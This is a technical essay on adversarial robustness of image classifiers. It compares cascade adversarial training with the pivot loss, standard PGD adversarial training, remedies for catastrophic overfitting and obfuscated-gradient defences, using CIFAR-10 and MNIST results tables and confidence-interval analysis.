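The first sum covers the m − k unmodified images in a batch, and the other two cover the k adversarial examples. E′ᵢ is the embedding of an adversarial example, and Eᵢ is the embedding of the image it came from. Na and colleagues used m = 128, k = 64, λ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.0001. They kept each original image in the batch alongside its adversarial version, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had replaced the original with the adversarial version.

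Suppose an image has the embedding (5, 1) and its adversarial version has (3, 2). The squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5. Training holds the first embedding, the "pivot", fixed and pulls only the second towards it. Na and colleagues also tried a version that moves both, with similar results on MNIST.

A network can also reduce this term without becoming more robust. Halving every logit cuts the squared distance from 5 to 1.25 and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The cross-entropy terms discourage this shrinking, but Na and colleagues observed smaller embeddings in networks trained with the pivot loss. In 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks, a larger λ₂ raised accuracy under iterative attacks and lowered it on unmodified images, and training failed when λ₂ exceeded 0.3.

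On MNIST, the pivot loss worked well even without a cascade. At a budget of 0.3, a network trained on one-step attacks had 60.2% accuracy under iterative FGSM and withstood the CW attack on 46 of 100 images. Adding the pivot loss raised these figures to 88.9% and 82 of 100, while accuracy on unmodified digits stayed at about 99.5%. These results may be weak evidence about harder datasets. Tramèr and colleagues point out that turning each MNIST pixel fully black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training.

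### The CIFAR-10 results

Na and colleagues compared six 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The FGSM and iterative FGSM columns give accuracy in per cent. The CW columns give the number of images, out of 100, for which the smallest successful change the attack found was larger than the budget.

| Training | Unmodified | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | Iterative, 2/255 | Iterative, 4/255 | CW, 2/255 | CW, 4/255 |
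|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (baseline) | 92.3 | 86.0 | 95.2 | 59.4 | 9.2 | 25 | 4 |
| One-step + pivot | 92.3 | 81.6 | 91.6 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 32 | 7 |
| Ensemble | 92.3 | 84.1 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 21.1 | 24 | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3 | 82.6 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 33.4 | 20 | 5 |
| Ensemble + pivot | 91.3 | 77.6 | 54.5 | 66.8 | 38.3 | 38 | 16 |
| Cascade + pivot | 91.5 | 82.4 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 42.5 | 27 | 15 |

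Cascade training with the pivot loss performed best under iterative FGSM at both budgets, but under CW, ensemble training with the same loss outperformed it at 2/255 and performed about as well at 4/255.

At 2/255, the plain cascade network scored higher than the baseline under iterative FGSM (69.3% against 59.4%), but it did worse under CW, withstanding the attack on 20 images while the baseline withstood it on 25. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the cascade's effect, because the first network behind the plain cascade had been trained with the pivot loss.

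### Label leaking

The baseline scored 92.3% on unmodified images and 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255, so the attack made the images easier for it to classify. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this on ImageNet, where a network trained on FGSM examples scored 76.6% on unmodified images and 87.0% on FGSM images at 16/255.

They named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the predictable pattern the network learns to recognise carries information about that label. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies one made without it. The least-likely-class attack doesn't use the correct label. At 16/255, Na and colleagues' baseline scored 90.7% under that attack and 95.2% under FGSM, so at least 4.5% of the labels had leaked.

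Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained and tested with attacks that don't use the correct label. But Na and colleagues had trained their baseline only on least-likely-class examples, and the effect still appeared when they tested it with FGSM. To find the cause, they compared the gradient at an unmodified image with the gradient after an FGSM step. In a 20-layer network trained with a one-step attack, the two gradients became slightly negatively correlated at budgets between about 1/255 and 3/255. Continuing in the original direction then lowers the loss, which helps the network. The gradients for FGSM images and least-likely-class images were also similar, which would explain why training on one kind affects the other.

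Na and colleagues argue that this is not gradient masking, since the network exposes its gradient and only distorts it along the attack's direction. But Tramèr and colleagues count such distortion as masking. Their usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term, because FGSM follows the gradient and misses adversarial examples that exist.

The iterative results show that FGSM missed many adversarial examples. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. The baseline scored 9.2% under iterative FGSM at 4/255, so its robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 9.2%, and FGSM overstated it by at least 86 points. By the same reasoning, the cascade network with the pivot loss has a robust accuracy of at most 42.5% at 16/255, well below its FGSM score of 69.1%.

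Most of the robustness to one-step attacks that cascade adversarial training appeared to lose had never existed. Na and colleagues describe their method as gaining robustness to iterative attacks while losing robustness to one-step attacks, and FGSM accuracy at 16/255 did fall from 95.2% to 69.1%. The lower score suggests that the gradients had become more informative. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar change with ensemble training on ImageNet, where one-step attacks also came closer to the loss that an iterative attack could reach.

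### Five steps or 350,000

Iterative FGSM also searched much less thoroughly than the CW attack. Na and colleagues set its number of steps by Kurakin and colleagues' rule, which gives 5 steps of 1/255 at a budget of 4/255. Their CW attack tried 7 values of the constant c and 25 of the threshold τ, with up to 2,000 steps for each of the 175 combinations, or up to 350,000 steps per image.

With only five steps, the attack has almost no room for error. If a pixel value has to rise by 4/255 but the first gradient has the wrong sign, the first step lowers the pixel by 1/255, and four correct steps then bring it to only 3/255 above its original value. If the first two steps are wrong, it ends only 1/255 above. Iterative FGSM also starts at the unmodified image, where one-step training tends to produce misleading gradients, and a random start would have avoided that point.

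The difference in accuracy between the two attacks was much larger for the cascade networks than for the baseline. At 4/255, the baseline scored 9.2% under iterative FGSM and 4 of 100 images under CW, a difference that could be chance. The plain cascade network scored 33.4% and 5 of 100, so cascade training added 24 points under the five-step iterative FGSM attack but only one image under CW's long search. With the pivot loss, the cascade network scored 42.5% and 15 of 100.

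The number of steps is the most likely reason for this gap. CW also uses a loss on the logits, but in Yu and colleagues' tests that change alone usually lowered CIFAR-10 defences' scores by only one to three points, compared with 27 here. The MNIST results also support this explanation. At a budget of 0.3, the rule gives iterative FGSM about 80 steps, and the pivot-loss network's two scores were only 7 points apart. Running iterative FGSM for a few hundred steps on the CIFAR-10 networks would have distinguished the two explanations.

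### How much can 100 images show?

The attack can take up to 350,000 steps per image, or 35 million steps to test one network on 100 images. Na and colleagues said they used only 100 images, ten from each class, because the attack requires so much computation. A different 100 images would have given somewhat different counts.

If a network withstands the attack on a share p of all images, the share in a random sample of n images varies with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.15 and n = 100, this is 3.6 percentage points. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, turns an observed share p̂ into a range of plausible true values:

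( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 100 under the Carlini-Wagner attack is about 9% to 23%. The 42.5% accuracy under iterative FGSM is far outside that range, so sampling error does not explain the gap between the two attacks.

Differences between networks are less certain, because both counts vary. The standard deviation of a difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). Multiplying it by 1.96 gives these approximate 95% ranges for the CW results, in percentage points:

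| Comparison | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade + pivot minus baseline | +2 (−10 to +14) | +11 (+3 to +19) |
| Cascade + pivot minus one-step + pivot | −5 (−18 to +8) | +8 (−1 to +17) |
| Cascade + pivot minus cascade | +7 (−5 to +19) | +10 (+2 to +18) |
| Cascade + pivot minus ensemble + pivot | −11 (−24 to +2) | −1 (−11 to +9) |
| Cascade minus baseline | −5 (−17 to +7) | +1 (−5 to +7) |

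Only two of the ten ranges exclude zero. At 4/255, the complete method probably beats the baseline, and adding the pivot loss to cascade training probably helps. The reversal between the plain cascade network and the baseline could be chance. Cascade training's clear lead under iterative FGSM does not show up under CW.

The CW results also don't show whether the cascade itself helps. Adding it to a network that already had the pivot loss raised the count at 4/255 from 7 to 15, but the range for that difference includes zero. At 2/255, the count fell from 32 to 27. The results don't distinguish cascade training from ensemble training either.

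The ranges treat the samples as independent. If all six networks were tested on the same 100 images, comparing their results image by image could be more precise, but the published totals don't allow it. Each row of the results describes a single trained network, though, and another training run might have scored differently. Testing all 10,000 images would have narrowed the uncertainty around 15% to about 0.7 points either way, but would have taken a hundred times as much computation.

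The true robust accuracy could still be below 9%, because a weak attack can only raise the count, while sampling error can raise or lower it.

### The black-box claim

Na and colleagues also claimed better robustness in the worst black-box case. They attacked each network with iterative FGSM examples at 16/255 from seven source networks with different starting weights. The lowest accuracy was 27.9% for the baseline and 63.9% for the cascade network with the pivot loss.

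The advantage disappeared in a second run in which the source and target networks swapped roles. The lowest accuracy was 41.0% for the baseline and 40.9% for the cascade network. Ensemble training with the pivot loss did slightly better, at 45.5%, but one-step training with the pivot loss reached 44.3% without any borrowed examples. Na and colleagues concluded from this run that adding cascade or ensemble training to the pivot loss improves the worst case, but their results don't support this for cascade training.

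In both runs, the cascade network's lowest accuracy under the transfer attacks at 16/255 was also far above its accuracy under the white-box CW attack at 4/255. The transfer attacks missed most of the adversarial examples that existed.

### An outside attempt to lower the figure

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Cascade adversarial training was one of only two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. They wrote that they were "unable to reduce the claims" and noted that Na and colleagues had already run a strong optimisation-based attack.

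This is better evidence that the evaluation was honest than that the defence is strong. The claimed robustness was already low, so an attack had little room to reduce it. Athalye and colleagues called the claim weaker than those made for other defences, and they put standard adversarial training at over 70% at the same budget.

They also give two different figures for the cascade network. Their summary table lists 15% at a budget of 0.015 (roughly 4/255), while their text says 16%. Na and colleagues report a count of 15 for cascade training with the pivot loss and 16 for ensemble training with the pivot loss, so 15% is correct and the 16% probably comes from the neighbouring row. With only 100 images, the difference has no practical meaning.

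### Adversarial Model Cascades

A later method has a similar name but works differently. Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018), in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, train a network against four attacks in turn:

1. FGSM.
2. Virtual adversarial perturbations (VAP), which change the image in the direction that most damages the network's probability for the correct class.
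3. Elastic adversarial perturbations (EAP), which search for a successful change while penalising a mixture of its L1 size (the sum of all the changes) and its L2 size.
4. PGD.

At each stage, a new model starts with the previous model's weights and trains on adversarial examples made against itself, or against a substitute network if the aim is black-box robustness. The current attack supplies 80% of the adversarial examples and previous attacks supply the rest, so that the model keeps its resistance to them. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues reported dismal results when they didn't pass the weights on. Na and colleagues' method instead passes adversarial examples from the first network to the second.

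On CIFAR-10, they compared the final model with the best of four networks that had each trained against a single attack. They published error rates, which the table converts to accuracy:

| White-box attack | Settings | Best single-attack training | Model cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Budget 0.3 | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| VAP | 1 iteration | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| EAP | 5 iterations, 1 value of the constant | 69.9% | 76.1% |
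| PGD | Budget 0.1, 5 steps | 36.5% | 37.5% |

The budgets are unusually large, since 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, but the searches are very short. The FGSM and PGD results also can't both reflect true robustness. PGD reduces accuracy to 37.5% at a budget of 0.1, so robust accuracy at 0.3 can be no higher, yet accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 is 89.4%. Training on one-step examples had made the one-step attack uninformative, as it had for Na and colleagues' baseline.

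The cascade gained one point under PGD. Vijaykeerthy and colleagues set aside 21% of the test data, or 2,100 images, for attacks. With samples of that size, the formula for differences gives an uncertainty of about 3 points either way for the gain.

Doubling PGD's steps and budget on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 2.4%. Because the budget changed too, this doesn't show that the original search had missed adversarial examples within the original budget of 0.1. Doubling EAP's search settings, including its iterations from 5 to 10, reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 6.1%. EAP has no fixed budget, so the longer search may have made larger changes as well. Still, such a large drop means that the 76.1% mostly reflects how soon the attack stopped.

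Vijaykeerthy and colleagues then added feature squeezing, which here rounds pixel values to fewer levels before classification, and reported large gains against the stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 50.4% at a budget of 0.1 to 61.8% at 0.2, although a working attack can't do worse with a larger budget. On MNIST, the combination scored 93.3% at a budget of 0.6, which is large enough to make all the images identical. Rounding gives PGD almost no usable gradient, so both results suggest that the attack failed.

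None of these tests included the CW attack, and all of the figures come from the method's inventors. Athalye and colleagues did not re-evaluate the method because they looked only at papers accepted for ICLR 2018.

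## Does standard adversarial training hold up under the same attacks?

Cascade adversarial training takes its iterative examples from an earlier network, so the current network never trains on multi-step attacks against itself. Standard adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues proposed in the same year, runs PGD against the current network at every training step. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of the test images correctly under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They also released a related network, and stronger attacks developed over the years have lowered its accuracy by only three percentage points.

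### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues start from a definition of what training should achieve:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst change the budget allows, which is the change an attacker looks for. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Ordinary training leaves out the inner maximum, and FGSM training replaces it with the result of one linear step.

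If the worst-case cross-entropy loss for an image is below 0.69, the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no allowed change can alter the predicted label. But PGD only returns the loss at the change it found, and a worse change may exist, so a small loss under PGD doesn't prove robustness.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images.
2. For each image, pick a random point within the budget and run PGD from there against the current weights. On CIFAR-10 this means 7 steps of 2/255, and on MNIST 40 steps of 0.01.
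3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, which replace the originals.

PGD needs no restarts during training because each image gets a new random start each time it reappears. On CIFAR-10, each training step computes seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the adversarial image as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights and moves when they do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies ignoring this movement. Let φ(θ) be the largest value of g(θ, δ) over all allowed δ. If a single δ* attains it, and g is smooth enough, then

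∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

Suppose g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5, the worst δ is 0.5. The worst-case value is θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 0.5 is 0.5, and differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ at 0.5 gives the same slope. An attack that stops at δ = 0.1 gives a slope of 0.1, which has the right sign but is too small. An attack that stops at δ = −0.1 gives a slope of −0.1, and a training step based on it makes the worst case worse. The theorem therefore helps only if the attack finds a δ close to the worst one.

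Neural networks don't meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem, because their loss has kinks. Many of their units are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Mądry and colleagues expect training never to land exactly on a kink. A second problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may be lower than the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that each local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region, and that the training step lowers the worst case over that region. Their argument doesn't cover the rest of the allowed region.

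"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" concludes that moving the model's weights against the gradient, computed at a worst-case change to the input, lowers the worst-case loss. It does not require that there be only one worst-case change, but its proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. If two changes tie for the worst, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other. The theorem therefore motivates adversarial training, but the case for the method rests on experiments.

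### 100,000 restarts

To see how good PGD's local maxima are, Mądry and colleagues picked five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region would be expected to be.

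From this they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. For a single image, 100,000 runs without an outlier suggest that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starts lead to one. These runs can't rule out a high maximum that PGD doesn't reach from any of those starts.

Two maxima with similar losses can also have different predicted labels. The correct class may be barely ahead at one and barely behind at the other, in which case only the second is an adversarial example. On MNIST, one run of 100 PGD steps reduced the network's accuracy to 91.8%, while 20 runs from different starts reduced it to 89.3%. So for at least 2.5% of the images, the single run missed an adversarial example that another run found.

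### The results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, and tested both on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

| Attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| Small random step, then FGSM | 95.0% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 45.8% |

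PGD with the margin loss left the PGD-trained network with 46.8% after 30 steps.

Training on FGSM examples looks 39 points better when FGSM is the only attack used. Adding a random first step to the attack exposed the weakness of Tramèr and colleagues' one-step-trained ImageNet network, but it barely affected the FGSM-trained network here. A defence can therefore pass that check and still fail completely.

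The PGD-trained network also behaves as a network with informative gradients should. More attack steps lower its accuracy, and white-box attacks lower it further than transfer attacks do. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made on an independently trained copy and 86.0% on those made on an ordinary network.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on unmodified digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper. But part of this robustness comes from thresholding pixels, which suits MNIST. The network's first layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters. Each has a single nonzero weight, so it computes ReLU(αx − β) for one pixel x and outputs zero when x is below a threshold.

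If the threshold is 0.5, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lowering a white one from 1 to 0.7 doesn't move it across the threshold. Under an L2 budget, an attacker can raise a few black pixels to 0.8, which does cross it, but PGD can't find this change because the gradient is zero for a pixel below every threshold.

PGD found no L2 adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white and can change which digit a person sees. An attack that uses only the network's labels, not its gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD suggested. PGD can therefore overestimate a network's robustness under an L2 budget even when its results for that network are stable under an L-infinity budget.

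### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remains attractive because it takes less compute than PGD training, and researchers have studied its failure closely. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly collapses to nearly zero during training, while accuracy under FGSM rises. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, credit Wong, Rice and Kolter with identifying it in 2020.

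Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse almost batch by batch in an 18-layer network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. During a single pass through the training images, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, with most of the drop occurring over about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

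Over the same interval, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. FGSM had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on harmless ones.

A short iterative attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed. This fits the cascade results, where five steps of iterative FGSM left far more images correctly classified than the CW attack did.

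Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM at budgets other than the 8/255 used in training. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Real robustness can't rise with the budget, so the network had learned to handle particular step sizes. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training examples that all lie at the same distance in much the same direction.

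Pan looks for the cause in the weights. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD, so minimising the training loss barely pushes the weights back towards robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output, with the one-step perturbation acting as a trigger for the correct label. These explanations are compatible, since a network that responds to such a trigger can have a low training loss without being robust.

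### Remedies for the collapse

One group of remedies adds randomness, for example by starting FGSM from a random point. Another penalises networks whose gradients change direction within the budget. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, varies the step size instead. It compares the gradient g at the starting point with the gradient g′ at the finished adversarial example, using a running average v of this ratio:

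sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the ratio is 1. SORA sets the maximum step to α₀/(1 − v), up to a cap, and draws each pixel's step at random below that maximum. A v of 0.9 allows steps of up to 10α₀, and a v of 0.5 only 2α₀, so the maximum step shrinks as the loss surface becomes more curved.

Training already computes both gradients, so comparing them takes almost no extra compute. The cosine between them also gives an early warning. In one run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

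Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The table compares this method with results from Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), using accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

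| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign (keeps gradients aligned) | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT (penalises changes in the logits) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET (removes label information from the attack's start) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
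| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM training scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best held-out accuracy under PGD, and that epoch usually comes before the collapse. The best one-step methods match PGD training with averaged weights in a third to a half of the time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reaches 49.62% on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the compute of FGSM training, by changing pixels more where gradients are larger. The same recipe collapsed in one of three runs when it used an ordinary FGSM step.

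The remedies are less dependable than you would expect from these averages. NuAT is among the best on CIFAR-10 but among the worst on Tiny-ImageNet. The results of FGSM training with a random start on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of more than five points across runs.

Pan's method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of the four runs with it, but Pan notes that the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%. In one run, raising the reset threshold from 8 to 10 points cut the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. One-step training can produce real robustness, but a multi-step attack is needed to check whether a given run has done so.

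### Fifteen per cent against seventy

Athalye and colleagues compare the cascade network's 15% accuracy under attack, at a perturbation budget of about 4/255, with more than 70% for standard adversarial training. The two figures come from different networks, attacks and test samples, so the gap needs checking before it can be used as evidence against cascade training.

They don't name the attack behind the 70% figure. The figure probably comes from a curve in which Mądry and colleagues plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, using 100 steps of PGD. To avoid relying on it, the table gives standard training's results at twice the budget used to test cascade training. This gives cascade training an advantage, because true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget.

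| | Cascade + pivot loss | Standard, narrow network | Standard, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 91.5% | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Accuracy under attack | 15% | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Attack | CW, up to 350,000 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| Test images | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Network width explains little of the gap. The wide network has ten times as many filters in most layers as the narrow one, but scores only 2.1 points higher under attack. The narrow network still scores nearly three times as high as the cascade network, even against an attack with double the budget. The cascade network has 110 layers, far more than the narrow network, so a lack of depth does not explain its lower score.

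Width matters more for unmodified images, where it adds 7.9 points. It also lets the network fit its PGD training examples, on which the average loss was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one. A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class, yet the wide network fails on more than half of the test images under attack. Most of the improvement on the training set did not carry over to new images.

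On unmodified images, the cascade-trained network is 4 points more accurate than the wide network and 12 points more accurate than the narrow one. Someone who expects few attacks might accept less robustness in return for that accuracy, but the accuracy doesn't make the cascade network more robust.

Cascade training also takes less computation, which can be estimated by counting the gradients computed for individual images. Na and colleagues made 94,000 weight updates for each CIFAR-10 network, on batches of 64 images and 64 adversarial versions. The attack and the update together take at most 192 gradient computations per batch, so at most about 18 million per network and 36 million for the two networks in a cascade. Making the stored iterative examples at 16 budgets adds about 8 million.

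Standard adversarial training for the same number of updates, with 128 images per batch and 8 computations per image, would take 96 million computations. Cascade training needs less than half as many on a network of the same size. This was a reason to consider it in 2017, but the best one-step methods now save a similar amount of computation and reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

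The small test sample can't explain the gap either. The 95% interval for 15 successes in 100 ends at about 23%, far below 43.7%. The standard-training figures come from 10,000 images, so their sampling error is only about one point either way.

The biggest difference between the two evaluations is the attack, since the cascade network faced a far longer search. One way to test how much this matters is to use the cascade network's result under a weaker attack. Even against five steps of iterative FGSM at 4/255, it kept 42.5% accuracy, less than the 43.7% that the narrow network kept with standard adversarial training against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, twice the perturbation budget.

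*ME-Net* (2019) ran attacks of increasing length on a standard PGD-trained network with 79.4% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 47.2% after 7 steps, 45.6% after 20, 45.1% after 100 and 45.0% after 1,000. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so a longer search is unlikely to bring such a network's accuracy near 15%.

The direction of the gap at 4/255 is clear, but its size is uncertain. A likely reason for the gap is that the stored iterative examples in cascade training were made against another network. As the second network learns to classify them, different perturbations can become the most harmful to it. The only examples made against its current weights come from a one-step attack, which a network can learn to defeat while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks.

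### The released network under later attacks

Mądry's group at MIT invited outsiders to attack its networks in two public contests. In MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the group first kept a network's weights secret and accepted only transfer attacks. The best of these reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. In December 2017 the group released the weights and began ranking white-box attacks. This network scores 87.14% on unmodified images, slightly below the 87.3% in the paper, because it comes from a different training run.

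| Year | Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD with the margin loss, 20 steps | 47.76% |
| 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which optimises many images jointly | 44.71% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted, which runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The MultiTargeted result comes from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019). The network's accuracy fell 3.01 points from the first 20-step PGD run to the lowest figure. Going from one to ten restarts accounts for 1.83 of those points, more than all the new methods combined.

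The MNIST network lost slightly more accuracy. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) initially reported 92.52% accuracy under a single 100-step PGD run and 89.62% with 50 restarts. By the time the contest closed in 2022, the best attack had lowered accuracy to 88.00%. The single run had therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 4.5 points, compared with at least 1.62 points for the 50 restarts.

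### Why the figure is stable, and where that stops

A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to resist that single step while other small changes to the input still cause errors. Training against PGD makes this harder, because the attack starts from a random point and recomputes its direction at every step. Distorted gradients that make the attack fail on one path may not do so on the next, so becoming robust is the easier way for the network to lower its loss.

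The FGSM-trained network's accuracy is 95 points lower under the best known attack than under its training attack. For PGD training, the gap is about six points, from the PGD-trained network's 50.0% under its 7-step training attack to the sister network's lowest accuracy of 44.03%.

Different attacks also give similar results on the sister network. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD with different losses and one attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Run separately, these three left 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75% of images correctly classified. Adding a gradient-free attack and counting an image as lost if any of the four succeeded lowered the figure only to 44.04%, so the attacks mostly succeed on the same images.

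Agreement of this kind is evidence but not proof. Adding PGD training to another defence also doesn't guarantee that its accuracy will hold up under stronger attacks. ME-Net combines PGD training with a step that deletes and reconstructs pixels. In the paper's own evaluation, one version's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 52.8% as the attack went from 7 to 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack later reduced the method's accuracy to 26.3%.

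Even the L-infinity result on MNIST shows some gradient masking. The gradient-free attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack each reduced it only to 90.57%. An attack that ignores gradients shouldn't beat attacks that use them. The threshold filters are a plausible cause of the masking.

The stability also holds only for the distance and perturbation budget used in training. Athalye and colleagues warn that training on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distances. MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark, therefore ranks CIFAR-10 models under nine types of attack, including L1 and L2 changes, elastic distortion and recolouring, each at 20 strengths.

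Standard adversarial training also does not optimise for L-infinity budgets larger than the one used in training. When Mądry and colleagues tested larger budgets, accuracy declined smoothly on CIFAR-10 but dropped sharply on MNIST just above the training budget of 0.3, probably because the network had learned thresholds tuned to that value.

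## When does an optimisation-based attack fail to find examples that exist?

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the gradients led the search away from one. Athalye and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart for nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on gradients that misled the attack, while the other two, cascade and standard adversarial training, did not. With better gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, by their own count, and one partly.

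### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

A defence obfuscates its gradients if following them does not help an attacker construct an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or point in the wrong direction. The defence may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or its calculations may be numerically unstable.
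- **Stochastic gradients** differ each time the attacker computes them, because the defence makes random choices whenever it classifies an image.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to use. They often occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row. If each of 200 steps shrinks a gradient by a tenth, it ends up at 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. If each step enlarges it by a tenth, it ends up 190 million times larger.

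Designers often cause these problems without meaning to. Thermometer encoding, for example, was supposed to make networks less linear, and its inventors built a special attack to test it.

### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the defences' claimed results with the original, weaker attacks, and later showed their own results to the defences' inventors. The drops in accuracy are therefore unlikely to come from faulty copies of the defences. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the whole test set. On ImageNet they used 1,000 random images and tried to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

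The table covers the seven defences with obfuscated gradients. Budgets are L-infinity on the 0-to-1 scale unless marked otherwise.

| Defence | Gradients | Dataset | Budget | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding + adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | No successful attack | 2% |
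| Image transformations | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | 1% of the image's L2 size | Over 60% | 0% |
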